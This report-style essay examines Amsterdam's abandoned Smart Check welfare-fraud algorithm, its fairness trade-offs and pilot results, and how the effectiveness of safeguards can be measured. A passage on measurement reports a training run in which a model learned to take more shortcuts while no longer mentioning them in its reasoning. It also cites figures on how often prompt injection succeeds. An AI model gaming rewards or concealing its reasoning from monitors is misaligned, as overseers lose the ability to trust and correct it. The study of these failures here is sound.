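The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up separate contributions from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model flagged applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

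The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the labels staff gave these cases were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been too quick to suspect a particular group, the model could learn the same bias, and a clear explanation of its score would not reveal the mistake.

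The training data also differed from the city's ordinary caseload. Over half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Suppose a model flags half of the applications that deserve investigation and a quarter of those that don't. Among 1,000 training cases, half of which deserved investigation, it would flag 250 correctly and 125 wrongly, so about 67 per cent of its flags would be right. Among 1,000 ordinary applications, of which 70 deserve investigation, it would flag 35 correctly and about 233 wrongly, so only about 13 per cent of its flags would be right.

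### Experts approved, clients objected

The city completed a data protection assessment and the FRAIA, the Dutch human rights assessment described earlier. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Staff answered the Council's questions, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It argued that using age to predict wrongdoing was discriminatory, and that the city was processing people's data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered the whole method disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

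The developers removed age and some other variables, but the city continued the project. In an account on its research website, the City of Amsterdam describes the Council's part in the development as crucial and its participation as meaningful. That is fair regarding the model's inputs, but the Council had asked the city to end the project and, as an advisory body, could not force it to do so.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes similar distrust in a study of benefit recipients, whose trust in AI rose only slightly even with a hypothetical right of appeal. If de Koning was right, the consultation could improve the model but could not settle whether the city should use one.

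The Council no longer exists. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the city's executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023. Nothing in the decision links this to Smart Check. Under the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), a newer advisory council on the welfare law has at most twelve seats and must reserve at least six for clients or their representatives.

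### Four measures of fairness

The city intended to cancel Smart Check if it could not correct any bias it found, so it had to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four common measures. A wrong flag here is one on an application that did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
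|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flags / everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags / applicants who did not warrant investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags / all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrong flags / everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

The model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, including 177 who did not warrant investigation. It flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, including 137 who did not warrant investigation. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be flagged by mistake, but each flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An investigator who sees only flagged applications could reasonably conclude that the model was harder on Dutch people, while an honest non-Dutch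 applicant could just as reasonably conclude that it was harder on non-Dutch people.

The measures conflict because the share of applications that warranted investigation differed between the two groups. The published percentages imply that it was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. Suppose a new model had a false positive rate of 25 per cent for both groups and caught half of the applications that warranted investigation in each.

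| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation | 600 | 470 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 235 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 133 |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 36% |
| False positive share | 10% | 13% |

This model would be perfectly fair by one measure, but Dutch applicants would fare worse on both measures in the last two rows. Some of the difference between 60 and 47 per cent may also come from the people who judged the applications. If they held non-Dutch applicants to a stricter standard, more of those applications would appear to warrant investigation.

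Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear that burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it concerned the efficiency of the model's predictions more than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

Their choice has a drawback. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70 per cent of all applicants in each group, the city would have counted it as fair. But among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, it would have flagged about 34 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent of Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications fell into that category.

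*The Fairness Handbook*, which the City of Amsterdam published in May 2022, includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. Developers reach the false positive share only if they trust the labels in their data. Otherwise the tree leads to counterfactual fairness, which examines whether a decision would change if, for example, only the applicant's age were different. The city had doubts about its own labels, so it had some reason to consider that approach as well. The handbook also advises developers to discuss the definition of fairness with a representative sample of affected people. The Participation Council had already stopped working with the project when the handbook appeared.

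### Correcting the bias

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

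The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before automating a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some records count more than others. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining applications, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data without using nationality as an input to the model. The new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

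However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. An imperfect model can't be equal on every measure when the groups differ, but a more accurate one makes fewer wrong flags of every kind and could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in arguing that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Still, Amsterdam was unlikely to narrow several gaps by reweighting, because reweighting doesn't give the model better information about who has made a mistake.

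Reweighting also increased the disparity for full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such bias is hard to detect because the groups quickly become small. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands produces 24 groups with an average of 67 people each. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of applicants, a tester would have about seven errors per group to compare.

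### The 2023 pilot

The city then used Smart Check on live applications, though accounts differ on the dates. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, and the City of Amsterdam's research website from April to August. The city's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Pulitzer Center reports that the pilot was planned to start in March and that nearly 1,600 applications were processed.

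During the pilot, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions on how to avoid trusting the model too much, which earlier experiments on human oversight had shown to be a real risk.

The results were poor. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The earlier bias against non-Dutch applicants had reversed, so Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

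Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications, as one would expect when over half the cases in the training data deserved investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained.

The city's research website gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' finding of more investigations at about the same success rate, which means more needless investigations. Outsiders can check the journalists' version more easily because their data and code are published. But the journalists' figures come from the city, which ran their tests on its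 own records because privacy law prevented it from sharing them. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

The city's description of the bias as inconclusive is more plausible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. At a rate 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women, and a gap of 18 people could fairly easily arise by chance. The true number of wrong flags may have been higher than in this example, which would make the evidence of bias stronger. But the city had required itself to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which was impossible with only a few months of applications. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

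Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, instead announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the pilot's end to autumn 2024, but the city's record supports the earlier date.

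### What each part caught

| Part | What it contributed | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments and expert advice | Measures against bias and over-reliance on the model | Several advisers approved a model that later failed |
| Consultation | Removal of age and other variables, and an early challenge to the whole idea | The Council could not stop the project |
| Tests on earlier applications | Discovery of bias by nationality, and a comparison with caseworkers | No check on parents, and no warning of the reversal |
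| Human review | A chance to drop a wrong flag before a full investigation | Investigations still rose |
| Live pilot | Evidence of new bias and extra investigations | Real applicants bore the errors |
| Political control | A decision to stop | Council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start |
| Public register | A description that anyone could read | No results from the pilot |
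| Outside audit | Discovery of the bias against parents | Published after the project had ended |

The pilot did the most to end the project, because it was the only test in which the model ran on the normal flow of applications. The earlier tests were still worth doing, because without them the city might have used the original model on the same 1,600 applicants, and that model was strongly biased against people with a non-Western nationality.

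The Participation Council reached the right practical conclusion 20 months before the alderman did. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said possible discrimination was one of its reasons. The council's forecast deserves only limited credit, because members distrusted the project from the start and would probably have opposed a model that passed every test. But their objection that the method was out of proportion to the amount of fraud did not depend on any test. The city could have answered it in 2022, before spending more money.

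The public register was the weakest of these safeguards. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among its advantages. The entry does not include the city's reasons for abandoning the model.

### Rotterdam without the tests

Rotterdam checked its welfare model much less than Amsterdam did. From 2017 it used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank everyone receiving welfare by estimated risk of fraud. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

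Rotterdam's developers had written code to check whether the model picked out certain groups too often, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run that code. The city also said it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias it could not remove. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the City of Rotterdam's entry in the national register, states that the model has been out of use since early 2022 and that the city stopped work on a replacement because it could not rule out bias. It also states that the model did not use age, which contradicts the journalists' analysis of the model they obtained.

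Both cities stopped using their models because they could not show that the models were free of discrimination. By then, Rotterdam's model had been in live use for more than four years, and Amsterdam's for a few months. The cities differed in other ways, and Amsterdam could learn from Rotterdam's experience, but the comparison suggests that early testing can greatly reduce the number of people a bad model affects.

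### Whether stopping was a success

Smart Check's supporters can fairly say that the city ran an experiment and accepted the result. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and many organisations would have treated that spending as a reason to continue. Bodaar now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, though he wonders whether the city was simply unwise to choose such a complicated system first.

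De Zwart thinks the project should never have reached a pilot. He told the city in November 2023 that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. In his view, the city had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She and a colleague also discussed whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

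The computer scientist Hilde Weerts reached a related conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to the summary in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, a fairness measure can show a difference between groups but not whether the difference is justified. Weerts still thinks such algorithms could work in some cases, but questions whether doing it properly is worth the expense.

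When the city stopped using Smart Check, applicants went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to this process was itself a decision. We don't know whether it left applicants better off. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker figures from the same months for comparison.

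The decision to stop was a success for the city's testing, because officials acted on a bad result before the model became permanent. But stopping did not make the selection of applicants any fairer than in 2019. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

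## How effectiveness is measured, and what other fields show

Amsterdam could compare Smart Check's bias with that of its caseworkers, but most organisations have less evidence. Many can show that they followed a procedure, and some can show that the procedure changed their AI system, but very few can show that fewer people were harmed. Surgeons have faced a similar problem, though their outcomes are easier to measure because hospitals record deaths.

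### Procedure, system and harm

A study of a safety measure can examine whether people carried it out, whether it changed the system, or whether harm decreased. The table applies these questions to the supermarket and to surgical checklists, which hospitals use to prevent mistakes during operations.

| Question | Evidence at the supermarket | Evidence in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Did people carry out the procedure? | Staff completed an impact assessment | A nurse recorded that the team used the checklist |
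| Did it change the system? | Recruiters open more low-scoring applications | Surgical teams discuss their plan before operating |
| Did harm fall? | Fewer capable applicants miss an interview | Fewer patients die or have complications |

A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the next, as symbolic compliance shows. Even if the supermarket dropped its rule about scores below 60, its recruiters might reject the same people after a quick glance. Harm can also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a labour shortage that leads the supermarket to interview nearly everyone. To tell whether the procedure reduced harm, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it.

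Most of the evidence on AI concerns procedures and systems. For example, counts of the audits published under New York City's Local Law 144 show whether employers carried out a procedure. The experiment with the ACM's ethics code tested whether the code changed people's decisions in hypothetical scenarios.

### Why studies of harm are rare

Before the supermarket bought the software, it never recorded how many capable people its recruiters rejected. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether the software has made hiring better or worse.

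Many harms also go uncounted. An applicant rejected because of a wrong score rarely learns of the error, and so cannot report it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scams and non-consensual sexual images made with AI are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

Organisations often introduce several measures at once. Suppose the supermarket retrains the model, corrects its online form and starts reading a sample of low-scoring applications in the same month. The number of capable people it wrongly rejects falls from 20 to 8 per 1,000 applicants. The supermarket can't tell which measures caused the fall, so it doesn't know which to keep if it has to save money. AI developers also combine safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. This is sensible, but it makes each safeguard's contribution harder to measure,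 especially when the model changes too.

Companies usually choose their own measures, and the choice can greatly affect how safe a product looks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the previous International AI Safety Report, examined prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text designed to get round its safeguards. According to developers' figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a company could truthfully report that attackers succeed about 7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 50 per cent with ten, or 97 per cent with 50.

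The worst harms may be so rare that there are no cases to count. If a type of disaster had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of five years without one (0.9⁵). A period without disasters is therefore weak evidence that safeguards work. Researchers have to measure something that comes before the harm, such as how often a model breaks a rule in testing, and this helps only if the measure remains linked to the danger.

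### When the indicator improves and the problem gets worse

Google found that this connection can break during training. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any product, that penalised a model for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

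*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, in the same number of tasks, 1,260 at the end.

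| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | Up 26% |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 | Down 10% |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 | About four times as many |

A developer who counted only the words would have thought the problem had more than halved, and one who counted the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a small improvement. Google also examined the solutions, so it could see that the problem had grown.

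In a comparable run, Google prevented the training from taking the written reasoning into account, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to keep quiet about shortcuts. However, Google examined only a small run, and the signs in the solutions measure shortcuts only indirectly. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that giving a model feedback on its reasoning might lead it to conceal suspicious steps. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

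Organisations can make the same mistake with people. If the supermarket gives managers a bonus for receiving fewer complaints, they might treat applicants better or make the complaint form harder to find. To find out which happened, the supermarket needs a second measure that the bonus doesn't affect, such as an outsider's check of a random sample of rejected applications.

### What reviews of AI risk management have found

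The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited", partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. The report covers research published before December 2025 and only general-purpose AI, so its conclusion does not extend to systems like Amsterdam's welfare model. It also says it is too early to assess in detail how new laws, including California's SB 53, will affect risk.

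At least 12 AI developers had published their own safety frameworks by the end of 2025, but outsiders had seldom assessed whether the developers followed them, and there was no standard audit for checking this. The frameworks also typically lacked the numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power.

Bengio and colleagues describe how the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, analysed 20 organisations that voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. Most combined measurements with expert judgement. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found companies kept their voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. The study did not measure whether keeping these promises prevented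 harm.

A safeguard may work well even if nobody has studied it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected. But governments that act early can lock in measures that don't work. They could reduce this risk by collecting data before a new rule takes effect, which is much easier than reconstructing a baseline years later.

### Surgical checklists

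A promising safety procedure can disappoint when it becomes compulsory, as one did in surgery. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Manila. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed the checklist with help from a research team led by the surgeon Atul Gawande. It requires the surgical team to pause and discuss matters such as the surgeon's plan at three points: before the patient is put to sleep, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

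After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks of publication.

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations before hospitals introduced the checklists with 106,370 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital or within 30 days of surgery was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after. The risk of complications was 3.86 per cent before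 and 3.82 per cent after. Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklists may still have had an effect. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. They rule out a fall of nearly half, as seen in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller one that would still matter. If the whole fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the later patients.

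The choice of measure mattered here too. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell significantly, from 1.94 to 1.78 per cent, but blood clots in deep veins rose from 0.03 to 0.07 per cent. A hospital official looking for good news could have cited the first result, and a critic the second. Urbach and colleagues made deaths their main outcome, a measure that is harder to define in a flattering way.

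### Why the results differed

According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Gawande suggested that the Ontario study included too few operations, that many were too simple and that three months was too soon to judge. The wide range of possible effects supports the first point. The second is less convincing because, although about 61 per cent of the operations were day surgery, the fall in deaths was also not significant among patients who stayed in hospital (from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent) or had emergency operations (from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent). The third is also less convincing because the results were similar when the researchers used longer and shorter periods.

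Another explanation is that hospitals recorded the checklist more reliably than they used it. In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, questions such reports. A hospital employee, often an operating-room nurse, usually decided whether the team had completed the list. A team can complete every item while the surgeon is thinking about something else, and the hospital will still report full compliance. The 2013 figures come from after the study period, so they can't show how teams behaved in the first months.

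Training may account for some of the difference. Urbach and colleagues note that earlier studies matched the WHO results only when hospitals also trained teams or introduced a wider safety system. Yet 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had some special programme or education for the checklist, so either the training was too weak or training is not enough. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital study with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but the overall death rate was 0.9 per cent before and 1.0 per cent after.

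The studies' designs leave the checklist's effect uncertain. Haynes and Urbach both compared hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, so other changes in care could have hidden or exaggerated its effect. None of the 13 studies reviewed in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* assigned hospitals or patients at random. Most plausibly, a checklist helps when it gets a team to talk, and helps much less when a hospital only has to report having used it.

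AI governance shares several of Ontario's conditions. Organisations have to adopt a procedure they didn't choose and report their own compliance to an authority that doesn't watch the work. But the analogy is limited, because surgery is in some ways an easier case. Everyone agrees on what a death is, hospitals record deaths, and surgeons perform thousands of similar operations a month. A surgical team also wants the patient to survive, whereas the supermarket saves money by leaving applications unread.

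### Study designs that would work for AI

A better study would compare organisations that have a safeguard with similar ones that don't have it yet. One way is to stagger its introduction. Suppose a group of 12 hospitals wants to give its committees the weekly report on dismissed sepsis alerts described earlier. It could start with three hospitals chosen at random and add three more every three months, so that every hospital gets the report within a year. If late treatment falls from 30 to 20 per cent of cases in the first hospitals, and from 30 to 24 per cent in those still waiting, researchers can attribute about 4 percentage points of the 10-point fall to the report.

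Regulators could also choose at random which companies to audit. If they audit only companies that attract complaints, the audited companies may look worse than others even when audits help. Random selection removes this problem, and it prevents companies from avoiding an audit by keeping applicants too uninformed to complain.

When a law applies to everyone in one place, researchers can compare that place with a similar one that has no such law. Pollution control has good data for these comparisons. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but lets them decide whether to carry out the plan. The law resembles AI rules that let companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Factories across the United States report their releases of listed chemicals to a federal register each year, so researchers can compare factories in states with and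 without a planning law. Even these figures come from the factories themselves, and they measure the hazard rather than the illness it causes. AI has no equivalent register of wrongful rejections or delayed benefits.

Comparing places with and without a law works poorly for measuring its effect on the largest AI developers. California's rules for them took effect a year before New York's, but the same few companies sell the same models in both states. If they become more careful because of California's law, New Yorkers benefit too, and the comparison shows no difference. Laws about how employers or public bodies use AI are easier to study this way because those organisations mostly operate in one place.

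Hiring software would suit a full experiment. Suppose a regulator identifies 400 employers that use it. The regulator randomly chooses 200 for an outside audit this year, with the power to order changes, and audits the other 200 next year. The employers still waiting form the comparison group.

Researchers then send every employer pairs of invented applications with equal qualifications, in which only one applicant has an employment gap, without knowing which employers have been audited. The outcome is the difference in interview invitations between applicants with and without gaps, which reflects the combined effect of the model, the recruiters and any rule about low scores. The regulator also records whether each audit took place and what the employer changed. If the audits took place and employers changed their software, but applicants with gaps still got fewer interviews, the regulator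 would know that the changes were the wrong ones.

Suppose employers invite 20 per cent of applicants without a gap and 12 per cent of those with one, and an audit would halve this difference to 4 points. The researchers would need about 2,750 pairs in each group, or 14 per employer, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. They would need more if employers differed greatly. The invented applications would take up recruiters' time, so the researchers should send no more than they need.

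Employers in both groups may use software from the same provider. If an audit leads that provider to repair its model for all its customers, employers in the waiting group improve too, and the study underestimates the effect of audits. The regulator could instead assign whole providers at random, but there may be too few providers for a precise result.

A randomised experiment can test part of a safeguard's protection, though it can't measure whether the safeguard prevents a disaster that has never happened. For example, a developer could let outsiders plant simulated break-ins among its agents' records, randomly assign each one to the current monitoring or a proposed improvement, and compare the shares that staff notice within a day. Anthropic took about seven months to recognise one real incident in its records, so even this limited test could reveal a serious weakness.
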